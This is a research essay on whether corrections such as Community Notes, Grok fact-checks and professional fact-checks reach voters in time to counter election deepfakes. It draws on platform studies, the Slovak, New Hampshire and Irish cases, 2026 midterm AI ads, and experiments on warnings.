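In practice, a Community Note needs at least ten ratings before X shows it to the public. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. The median time before a post got its first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the mean was 65.7 hours because some notes came extremely late. Successful notes took a median of 6.2 hours to be rated helpful after they were written, so much of the delay probably came before anyone had written one.

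In other samples, the median delay between a post and its note ranges from 14 to 18 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that Chuai and colleagues studied appeared within 5.75 hours of the post, and the fastest took about 75 minutes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears.

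Most Community Notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X showed 10.0% of the 437,396 notes in its data from November 2022 to July 2024. Nearly a third of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. The share of posts with a visible note is a little higher, because several people may write notes on the same post. It was about 15% in Chuai and colleagues' data, which excludes misleading posts on which nobody proposed a note. The share of notes that raters find helpful has been falling since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

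Delays are worse during fast-moving events. ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation, sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. With that delay, a note on the invented bribery recording, posted at 8 a.m. on Monday, would appear at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, ten hours after the polls closed. With the usual median delay, it would appear late on Monday night.

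### What a note does once it appears

Notes slow the spread of the posts they are attached to. Chuai and colleagues matched each post with a visible note to a similar post without one, then compared how reposts changed after the note appeared. The note cut later reposts by 62% on average, from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% by the twelfth. Reposts in the two groups had followed similar trends before the notes appeared, which makes the comparison more credible.

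The fall was somewhat smaller for political posts, at 58%, and for authors with many followers, at 56%. It was larger for posts with images or video than for those without, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to counter deepfakes.

*Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) examined about 40,000 posts from March to June 2023. Reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, while replies and views fell less. The fall in views is more relevant to an election because a voter can be misled by a post without sharing it.

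Over a misleading post's first 36 hours, the effect is much smaller. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes prevented only 15.3% of the reposts such a post would otherwise have received. A note stops most later sharing, but by the time it appears, most of the sharing has already happened. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, they calculated, the reduction would have been 53.1%. Notes that appeared after more than a day made no statistically significant difference to the total.

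Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes scored just below it, and found that a visible note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. Researchers at the University of Rochester found a smaller effect, with authors 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. Deletion stops the post from spreading, but it also removes the note, so people who saw the fake earlier can no longer return to it and find the correction.

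### Whether AI has made notes faster

Most of these figures predate September 2025, when X began letting AI systems propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's Community Notes team, reports that X was showing 86% more notes a day by September 2026 than just before the change. In June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. No human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a visible note, so many of these AI notes filled gaps.

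The Community Writer also starts quickly. When it and someone else both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. X sends AI writers lists of posts that users have questioned. Half the posts on the longest list were added within about three hours of being posted, and a tenth within nine minutes.

But a proposed note helps nobody until it is rated, and X leaves the rating to human volunteers. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), users and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while the number of ratings per note fell by 35%. AI can write far more notes, but these figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. To reduce the demand on volunteers, the Community Writer deletes notes that seem likely to fail, and in June its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

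The delay can persist even when AI writes the notes. In a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, AI-written notes took a median of 7.4 hours to earn a helpful rating, against 5.9 hours for human-written notes, and a smaller share ever earned one. The AI submitted its notes late, which left people less time to see and rate them. Poor quality does not seem to be the explanation, because raters rejected far fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful.

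Another way to save time is to reuse notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes publishing notes by precedent, and *Community Notes Across Platforms* examines whether notes from X could answer the same claims on Bluesky. Either approach could help once copies of a fake begin to circulate, but not when a newly forged recording first appears, because there would be no earlier note to reuse.

### Asking a chatbot

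Users who don't want to wait for a note can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled such questions from January and February 2026. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, only 3.3% had a visible note in X's data release of October 1, 2026. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

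The 3.3% figure somewhat understates how often Community Notes corrects false posts. Grok rated about half of the posts true, and those did not need correcting. Among the posts it rated false, 7.0% had a visible note. Wack and Warren also had to leave out deleted posts, and some users may have deleted theirs because of a note. Even so, Grok responded far more often and far sooner than Community Notes.

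A fast answer may still reach very few people. A note appears on the post itself, where every later reader can see it, but Grok's reply appears under the question that prompted it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined about 169,000 exchanges and found that the replies often had small audiences. As counter-speech, these replies mainly help people who already have doubts.

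The accuracy of AI chatbots depends heavily on the question. Wack and Warren cite a test in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that several chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. But Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error in the company Forum AI's study of more than 3,100 questions.

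Those tests mostly concern claims in words. Only about 5% of the questions in Wack and Warren's sample asked whether an image or video was authentic, and chatbots do much worse on that task. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 false videos with OpenAI's video generator Sora, removed the watermarks with a free tool and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. Refusals to answer counted as failures, though they may do less harm than the confident wrong answers that the testers often received. With the watermarks left on, Gemini made no mistakes and ChatGPT missed 7.5%, so the chatbots seem to have relied mostly on the watermark.

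Newer systems have not solved the problem. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

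A chatbot can check a familiar conspiracy theory against years of published articles, but nobody has yet written about a recording that appeared this morning. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar trouble with breaking news. Grok made mistakes in the first days of the war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. The British charity Full Fact routinely asks chatbots about the claims it is checking just before it publishes its findings, and some chatbots said that AI-generated political banners were real.

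Without a correction, people can't reliably spot fakes by looking closely. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested viewers on real and AI-generated videos of people speaking in public, a format that includes official statements and studio interviews. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. At those rates, viewers who watched 100 of each would label about 53 fakes and 24 real videos as fake, so nearly a third of the videos they labelled fake would be real.

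*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that specialised detection software performed close to chance on its test videos, and that Gemini flagged only about a third of the AI-generated videos that had fooled human reviewers. People who write and rate notes therefore need outside evidence, such as a candidate's schedule or the original footage, and finding it takes time.

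### Who later sees the fact-check

Professional fact-checkers are slower than Community Notes. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) started with 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 midterms. This avoids the bias of the many studies that include only rumours somebody has already checked.

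Fact-checkers addressed 47% of the rumours, but only 37% of those that began before election day. The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, by which time users had made 79% of the posts about it. With a four-day delay, a fact-check of the bribery recording would come out on Friday, three days after the election.

The fact-checks also did not spread widely. Posts linking to one made up 1.2% of the conversation about the fact-checked rumours. Among users who joined that conversation, 4.15% of those on the left and 0.30% of those on the right shared a fact-check. Links are an incomplete measure, because users can correct a rumour in their own words or read a fact-check without sharing it.

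Estimates of how many people see both a falsehood and its correction vary widely. Wack and colleagues cite research on the 2016 election which found that fewer than 3% of people who visited an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check. A survey about early COVID-19 rumours, *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021), gives a much higher figure, though still under half of those who had seen a rumour. The survey relied on people's memories and counted any official source that confirmed or denied the claim. A prominent denial by a candidate for governor might reach a larger share of people than either figure suggests, because news outlets would repeat it.

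### Private messages

A Community Note can attach only to a public post. If someone downloads a recording and sends it to friends, the note does not go with it, and there is no equivalent for robocalls like the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire.

The best evidence comes from India, Indonesia and Colombia, where *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) identified 275 pieces of misinformation in group chats. It found at most one correction by group members in India, one in Indonesia and none in Colombia. Yet professional fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275, or about 35%. The researchers concluded that the fact-checks were probably not reaching these groups, but could not rule out that people had seen them and shared the falsehoods anyway.

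Some members may have corrected a friend in a separate message, which the study would have missed. American voters also use different apps and may behave differently. But the finding fits Rebecca Green's worry that a candidate may not learn of a fake sent by text or phone until it is too late. Public counter-speech requires someone to notice the fake and have somewhere to answer it.

### How many voters the correction would miss

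These measurements make it possible to estimate how a correction to the bribery recording would fare. The simplest version rests on four assumptions:

- The recording's total audience is 400,000. (Under the next assumption, all but about 6,000 of them hear it before the polls close.)
- The number of new listeners halves every six hours.
- From the moment the correction appears, everyone who hears the recording also sees the correction.
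- The correction later reaches 30% of the people who heard the recording earlier, before they vote.

The share of the audience that hears the recording before a correction at *t* hours is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/6), or 29% at three hours and 82% at 15 hours. If the audience is 400,000 and the correction never reaches 70% of these listeners, about 82,000 people miss a three-hour correction and about 230,500 miss a 15-hour one.

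The table also shows what happens if the audience gathers at the speed of an ordinary tweet, or if the correction reaches only 3% of earlier listeners.

| New listeners halve every | Correction appears after | Hear the recording first | Never hear the correction, if it reaches 30% of them | Never hear the correction, if it reaches 3% of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 117,200 | 82,000 | 113,600 |
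| 6 hours | 15 hours | 329,300 | 230,500 | 319,400 |
| 80 minutes | 3 hours | 315,900 | 221,100 | 306,400 |
| 80 minutes | 15 hours | 399,800 | 279,900 | 387,800 |

Under the six-hour assumption, 84% of the audience will have heard the recording after 16 hours. This is fairly close to the measured rate for reposts: *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* found that 80% of retweets had happened by then. If the audience instead grows as fast as views of an ordinary tweet, even a correction at 11 a.m. on Monday comes too late for more than half of the 400,000.

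A three-hour note would be unusually fast, since only 5.2% of the visible notes in Chuai and colleagues' study appeared within four hours. The candidate could issue a denial much sooner, though none of these studies measures how quickly candidates respond. However, a denial on the candidate's own account doesn't appear beside the recording, so many later listeners would miss it, contrary to the third assumption. Many people who hear a copy of the recording on a post without a note would also miss the correction.

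The 30% figure is the least certain. It lies between the 2016 and COVID-19 estimates, but neither measured how many people saw a correction within a day and a half. Early voting makes 30% even harder to reach, because a note posted on Monday night is too late for anyone who heard the recording that morning and voted that afternoon.

X may also never show a note. A faked recording of a candidate for governor confessing to bribery would attract more raters than most posts, which improves the chances that a note appears. But it would also divide raters along party lines, and X shows a note only if people on both sides find it helpful. The candidate's opponents might reasonably want proof that the recording is fake before they rate the note helpful.

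An early note also means that fewer people hear the recording at all, which the table does not show. After three hours, about 283,000 of the 400,000 have not yet heard it. If a note reduced new listeners by 62%, as it reduced reposts, about 175,000 of them would never hear it. After 15 hours, the same note would keep only about 44,000 people from hearing it. Both estimates are probably too high, because Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduce views less than they reduce reposts.

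## What happened when fakes appeared in real campaigns

Platform data show how corrections usually spread, while individual campaigns show who answered a fake, what they could prove and what got in their way. Between 2023 and 2025, fakes meant to pass as real appeared in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland, each within about three days of a vote. The best-known deepfakes of the 2026 US midterms were mostly paid ads from named sponsors, and they raise different problems.

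### Slovakia: a private conversation

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on September 30, 2023, a recording began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. The conversation never took place. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted the recording on Telegram at 12:05 a.m. on September 28, according to the International Press Institute.

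Šimečka and *Denník N*, Tódová's newspaper, immediately called the recording fake, according to a WIRED article quoted in Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. But Tódová's account in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* suggests a delay. She recalls that a fan sent her the recording the day before the election, at least 24 hours after Harabin's post, and that she at first dismissed it as too silly for anyone to believe. Rebecca Green's point that candidates cannot deny a fake until they know about it applies to journalists too.

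Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, told The Dial that over 100,000 people had seen the recording on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Others received it in chain emails with a transcript attached. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) also reported that tens of thousands of people heard it. No comparable figure exists for the denials.

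Slovak law made those denials harder to spread. The recording appeared during the 48 hours before the vote, when politicians and the media are supposed to stay silent. AFP's fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation, but news outlets had little freedom to broadcast that finding. Meta's policy on manipulated media did not apply to the recording because it covered only fake videos, not audio.

Under *Mills v. Alabama*, an American state probably could not impose a pre-election silence like Slovakia's, so American broadcasters could have played the recording alongside an expert's analysis until the polls closed. The Slovak case is therefore weak evidence that counter-speech would fail in the United States, although the late discovery and the chain emails could happen anywhere.

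Robert Fico's party, Smer, beat Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes, or five percentage points. For the recording to have decided who came first, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it, since each switch changes the gap by two votes. That is more than half of the 130,000 people Barca counted on Facebook and Instagram. Many of them presumably supported other parties, so such a large effect is unlikely. But Barca's figures leave out everyone who heard the recording only by email or on Telegram. A much smaller effect could also have moved a few seats, which matters because Slovak parties govern in coalitions.

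### New Hampshire: Biden's cloned voice

The New Hampshire calls went out on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, said thousands of potential voters received them, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) put the number of calls in the tens of thousands. An imitation of President Biden's voice used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told people to skip the primary and save their votes for November. The caller ID falsely suggested that a prominent local Democrat was calling.

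The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office opened an investigation at once and told voters on January 22 to disregard the message. It did not announce that it had traced the calls until February 6, two weeks after the primary, in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Voters needed to know only that the call was fake and that voting in January would not stop them from voting in November. A state official could tell them both before the polls opened, without tracing the calls first.

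The harder problem was reaching the people who had answered the robocall. News warnings reach people who follow the news, and they may not be the same people. Robocalls are easier to correct than viral videos in one way, because phone companies keep records of the numbers they connect. In principle, officials could call those numbers with a correction. They would need the records within hours, though, and in New Hampshire the attorney general took 16 days to name the source.

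Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, later faced criminal charges. He denied that the calls had reduced turnout and, as Fortune (2024) reported, pointed out that Biden had won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. But Biden's margin does not show how many of his supporters stayed at home. Suppose 20,000 people heard the call and 2% of them skipped the primary because of it. Then 400 people would have lost their vote regardless of the result, and Biden could still have won easily.

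### Ireland: a withdrawal that never happened

Ireland chose a president on October 24, 2025. On the night of October 21, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake news bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An imitation of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the independent candidate Catherine Connolly had left the race. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*, the video then cut to a synthetic Connolly confirming the withdrawal "with great regret".

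Connolly condemned the video as a fabrication, and Meta removed the account on Wednesday, October 22, after the video had been up for almost 12 hours. The Irish Times (2025) reported that Meta acted after a call from the *Irish Independent*, while the Irish Examiner credited the Electoral Commission. In both accounts, Meta acted only after someone outside the company alerted it. Meta said it usually removes deepfakes within seconds, according to The Irish Post. But earlier videos from the same account, which falsely claimed that voters had spoilt more than half of all ballots, had stayed up for days.

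Osborne reports in *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* that Facebook users viewed the fake bulletin almost 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times. The Irish Examiner reported tens of thousands of views on X. Connolly's denial made news across the country, so it probably reached more people than the video did.

Connolly's statement that she was still running was much stronger evidence than a denial of bribery, because a candidate who had really withdrawn would have no reason to say it. Her statement was close to proof, and any reporter could confirm it with her campaign.

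Only Šimečka and Tódová could say from memory that the recorded conversation never happened, and listeners who believed the recording had reason to distrust them both. This makes the Slovak recording the closest real counterpart to the invented bribery confession. Despite the blackout, a state arguing that counter-speech fails would do better to cite this recording than the fake bulletin from Ireland.

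Connolly won in a landslide. Turnout was 45.8%, up 1.9 percentage points on the 2018 election, according to International IDEA. Neither the result nor the turnout shows that viewers disbelieved the video. Ireland has about 3.6 million eligible voters, so even if 30,000 different people had watched it on Facebook and all had stayed at home, turnout would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

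### The 2026 midterms: synthetic opponents

American campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which cites the journalism institute Poynter. The $187 million was less than 2% of all ad spending, which had passed $10 billion by late October, according to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

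James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an ad in which a deepfake of Talarico read out posts from X. PolitiFact explained that Talarico had written the posts but had not recorded the readings. A report in The Express Tribune (2026) called the video realistic and described experts' fears that such ads would confuse or deceive voters.

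An ad from the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, went further. It showed Talarico drawing in a Bible with crayons and rewriting Genesis to make God nonbinary. Dale Leal reported that the ad drew on real remarks by Talarico but put them in a scene that was hard to believe. A notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in, so viewers who scrolled past before then missed it.

Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described several more:

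- In Georgia, a Republican super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. It did not disclose its use of AI, and Georgia law did not require it to.
- In Michigan, another super PAC put the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in an invented family photo and had him play a board game with a "Death to America" card. That ad disclosed its use of AI in text and in speech.
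- In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, had a synthetic Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, announce that AI had made the ad.

Most viewers probably realised that El-Sayed had not played that board game. The family photo is more troubling because it shows something ordinary that could have happened. One ad can contain both an obvious joke and a plausible forgery, and a single disclaimer does not distinguish between them.

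The targets mostly objected to the use of deepfakes. Ossoff told C-SPAN, a public affairs network, that the ad "should come down immediately". Shapiro's spokesperson called Garrity's ad cheap and dishonest. Talarico told NBC that such videos were "lying about a candidate" and that, as a state legislator, he had tried to ban them. Although Ossoff was a prominent senator with time to answer, his C-SPAN interview probably reached fewer Georgians than the super PAC's advertising did.

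These fakes were easy to expose but hard to answer. When a synthetic Talarico reads Talarico's real posts, he can truthfully reply that the video is fake, but that doesn't address the criticism. If the posts are misleading out of context, he has to supply the context, just as he would if a newspaper ad had printed them. The deepfake also adds a voice, facial expressions and a manner of speaking that he never used, and viewers may remember those expressions even after being told they were fabricated.

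Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that some political operatives expected such ads to backfire. They said most voters could recognise AI content and might think its sponsors dishonest. Talarico then beat Paxton and took the seat from the Republicans, as CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reported.

After Republican losses across the country, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The election results can't establish the title's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. Paxton might have lost by more without the ads, and Republicans might have lost for unrelated reasons, such as the national mood or their choice of candidates.

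The next round of ads may be harder to answer in public. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reported that data gathered by AI companies during the midterms would help campaigns aim future ads at very specific audiences. If a campaign shows a deepfake only to a few thousand selected voters, the press and the politician it attacks may never see it.

### Counting election deepfakes

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026, 164 by early September and 220 by October 11. Its researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for signs of AI in ads they already monitored. In the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz said they could catch "obvious deepfakes" but missed subtler uses, so the list overrepresents crude fakes. It also covers only ads, so it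 would probably not include an anonymous post like the invented bribery recording.

Ads without AI disclaimers made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). That works out to an average of roughly $550,000 for each ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 for each ad with one. The number of ads without disclaimers doesn't measure how many were deceptive, because some were too absurd to fool many people.

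In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, a forger could have made similar content without AI by hiring an editor or a voice actor for no more than a few hundred dollars. According to The Dial, even the Slovak recording was partly a crude splice of existing recordings.

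These findings strengthen the objection to laws that cover AI fakes but not fakes by a skilled impressionist. But AI may still make a difference, because hiring a voice actor takes time and creates a witness, while a forger with cloning software can work alone on the night before an election. The findings also don't show whether anyone corrected the 39 deceptive fakes in time, and the most successful forgeries are the most likely to be missing from any such database.

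### What an election result can show

A narrow defeat after a fake doesn't show that the fake caused it. Forgers have the most to gain in close races, so fakes would often come before narrow defeats even if they never changed a vote. Rallies, ads and candidates' mistakes in the final days can also affect the result. To show that a fake decided an election, a researcher would have to estimate how the same people would have voted without it. That depends on how many voters encountered the fake, how many still believed it when they voted and how many of those voted differently as a result. For Slovakia, the only one of these figures available is a minimum for how many voters encountered the fake.

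The lack of a proven case is equally weak evidence that fakes are harmless, because ordinary methods would miss an effect large enough to decide a close race. Suppose the bribery recording moves 15,000 votes to the other candidate, as in the earlier example, and two million people vote. The victim's support falls by only 0.75 percentage points. Suppose also that pollsters survey 1,000 people before the recording appears and another 1,000 afterwards. When a candidate has about half the vote, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four points between two such polls. Each poll would need about 34,000 people to distinguish a fall of 0.75 points from chance. If the recording came out 36 hours before voting ended, pollsters would hardly have time for the second poll.

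Robocalls are easier to study, because American states record who voted, but not whom they voted for. A researcher with the list of numbers called in New Hampshire could compare turnout among people who received the fake Biden message with turnout among similar voters who did not. With 10,000 people in each group, turnout two percentage points lower among the recipients would be too large a difference to attribute to chance. The groups might still differ in other ways, since Kramer did not choose the numbers at random. This method would not work for the Slovak recording, even with a complete list of listeners, because the recording may have changed which party people chose, and the ballot is secret.

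## Whether a correction undoes the effect of a convincing fake

Experiments can show how a fake changes people's minds because researchers decide at random who sees the fake and who sees a correction. Election results can't show this. The experiments on deepfakes measure whether people believe the depicted event happened, how they feel about the politician, and whether they would vote for that person. A correction could fix the false belief without changing how people feel about the politician or whether they would vote for them.

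### Whether video deceives more than text

Defenders of deepfake laws argue that a recording persuades people in a way that a written lie does not. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. The invented scandals deceived 42% of people who watched a deepfake, 44% who heard audio and 42% who read text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In preprint figures reported by Nieman Lab, a deepfake lowered people's feelings towards Senator Elizabeth Warren by 4.53 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who saw nothing. The differences between the deepfake's effect and those of text and audio were small enough to be chance.

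Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* that people were more likely to believe something had happened if they saw it on video, but that video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

These results support the challengers, who say that a new medium does not need a new rule. But Barari and colleagues ran their experiments in fall 2020, with 5,724 respondents, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog post about the research. Convincing deepfakes were hard to make then, and today's are much better.

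Better fakes could widen the gap between video and text. In experiments with 2,215 participants, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that people told real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound and pictures than with only a transcript. Flaws in the voice or face presumably helped them spot some of the fakes. A fake without those flaws would still have the realism of video but would lack those clues.

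Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, came close to the comparison a state would need to show that forged recordings differ from other lies. The experiment showed 2,085 participants fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The fake videos damaged people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. However, videos made with traditional editing did as much harm as AI deepfakes. That result supports a law against all forged video more than a law limited to AI.

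Amateurs' fakes have produced less consistent results. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes of political scandals on 443 people. In some cases they reduced reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. The difference between deepfakes and text was clearer for memory. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reported that 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake.

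The scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found that deepfakes can change opinions of public figures but that it was unclear whether they do so more than other misinformation, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. Dan's experiment is good evidence of a difference, but a state relying on it would have to explain why other researchers did not find one.

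### Viewers who knew the video was fake

Even if a forged video is no more deceptive than a written lie, it could be harder to correct. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on people who learned that a video was fake before they watched it. The first two are unusually similar to the invented bribery recording. American participants watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers used face-swapping software to put one actor's face on another's body.

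Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfake videos exist. A control group watched a version with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely yes). The second experiment had 275 participants and also tested a real video of an actor playing Carter, with the same script.

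| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control (confession inaudible) | −0.29 | not tested | not tested |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the average guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the rating was still 0.91 points above it, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. The warning looks slightly less effective when judged by participants' individual explanations. Of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 32 thought Carter was guilty because of the video, compared with 16 of the 34 who had read the specific warning.

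Some of those 16 may have disbelieved the warning, but that does not explain the whole result. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. People who read the warning also thought him less suitable for a public position than the control group did, a judgment closer to what matters in an election.

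The third experiment, with 223 participants in the United Kingdom, used newer technology and a more trivial offence. In the video, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Of the 30 participants who read the warning and accepted that the video was fake, 15 still relied on it.

These results weaken Justice Kennedy's claim in *Alvarez* that refutation works. Everyone in the group received the refutation early, and it convinced most of them that the video was fake, yet many still used the video to judge Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them.

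The 60% figure is imprecise because each group in the second experiment had fewer than 50 people. Carter was also fictional, and the researchers acknowledge that a fake video inside an invented story may have confused people about what counted as evidence. People watching a film still consider the murderer guilty even though they know the film is fiction, and some participants may have treated Carter's confession the same way. Their written explanations gave no sign of this confusion, but the experiments can't rule it out.

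Unlike a real candidate for governor, Carter had no record, no supporters and no chance to reply. Voters would also know much more about a real candidate than they could learn from a 60-second video.

A fake may change some viewers' opinions even if they don't find it believable. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people different kinds of misleading video of the same politician. Viewers rated the deepfake low on credibility, but it still left them with a false belief and a worse view of the politician.

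### Why a falsehood outlasts its correction

Psychologists had documented this pattern, which they call continued influence, long before deepfakes. A falsehood keeps affecting people's judgments after they learn that it is false. One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and if a correction removes a piece without offering another account of what happened, they keep using the discredited piece.

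In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested a case with an obvious gap of this kind. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run by an unidentified driver. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician, Christian Whittaker, while a control group saw no video. Each of the two experiments had 1,250 participants in the United Kingdom, so the groups were several times larger than Clark and Lewandowsky's.

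A warning before the video again reduced its effect without eliminating it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover saying that the witness sought publicity and had fraud convictions. With both the warning and this voiceover, the video still had about half the effect it had on an unwarned group who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

Some of that remaining suspicion may be reasonable. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", and the control group had heard no accusation against Whittaker. A participant who thought there was a one-in-five chance the warning was mistaken should suspect him a little more than someone in the control group. Spearing and colleagues chose the wording because real warnings are often uncertain, and a hurried fact-check of a new recording would probably be uncertain too.

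The gap explanation suggests that a good correction should replace the false account with another one. In the hit-and-run story, that would mean identifying the real driver. If the candidate in the bribery recording took no bribe, only the recording's existence needs explaining, and a correction can do that by showing who forged it or which real speech supplied the voice. Tracing a forgery this way takes longer, as the search for the source of the Biden robocalls showed.

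Spearing and colleagues note that corrections often eliminate the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of a person. They suggest that their own result differed because the accusation concerned one specific incident. A forged confession to taking a bribe also concerns a specific incident, so their less encouraging result is probably the better guide to how well a correction would work.

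### Fact-checks after the video

In the experiments with John Carter and Christian Whittaker, the warning came before the video. Most corrections in a campaign come afterwards, and Dan's experiment is the best evidence that these can work. In it, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm from the fake videos and in some cases eliminated it. Because the harm had extended to voting intentions, this supports counter-speech more strongly than a result about factual belief alone would.

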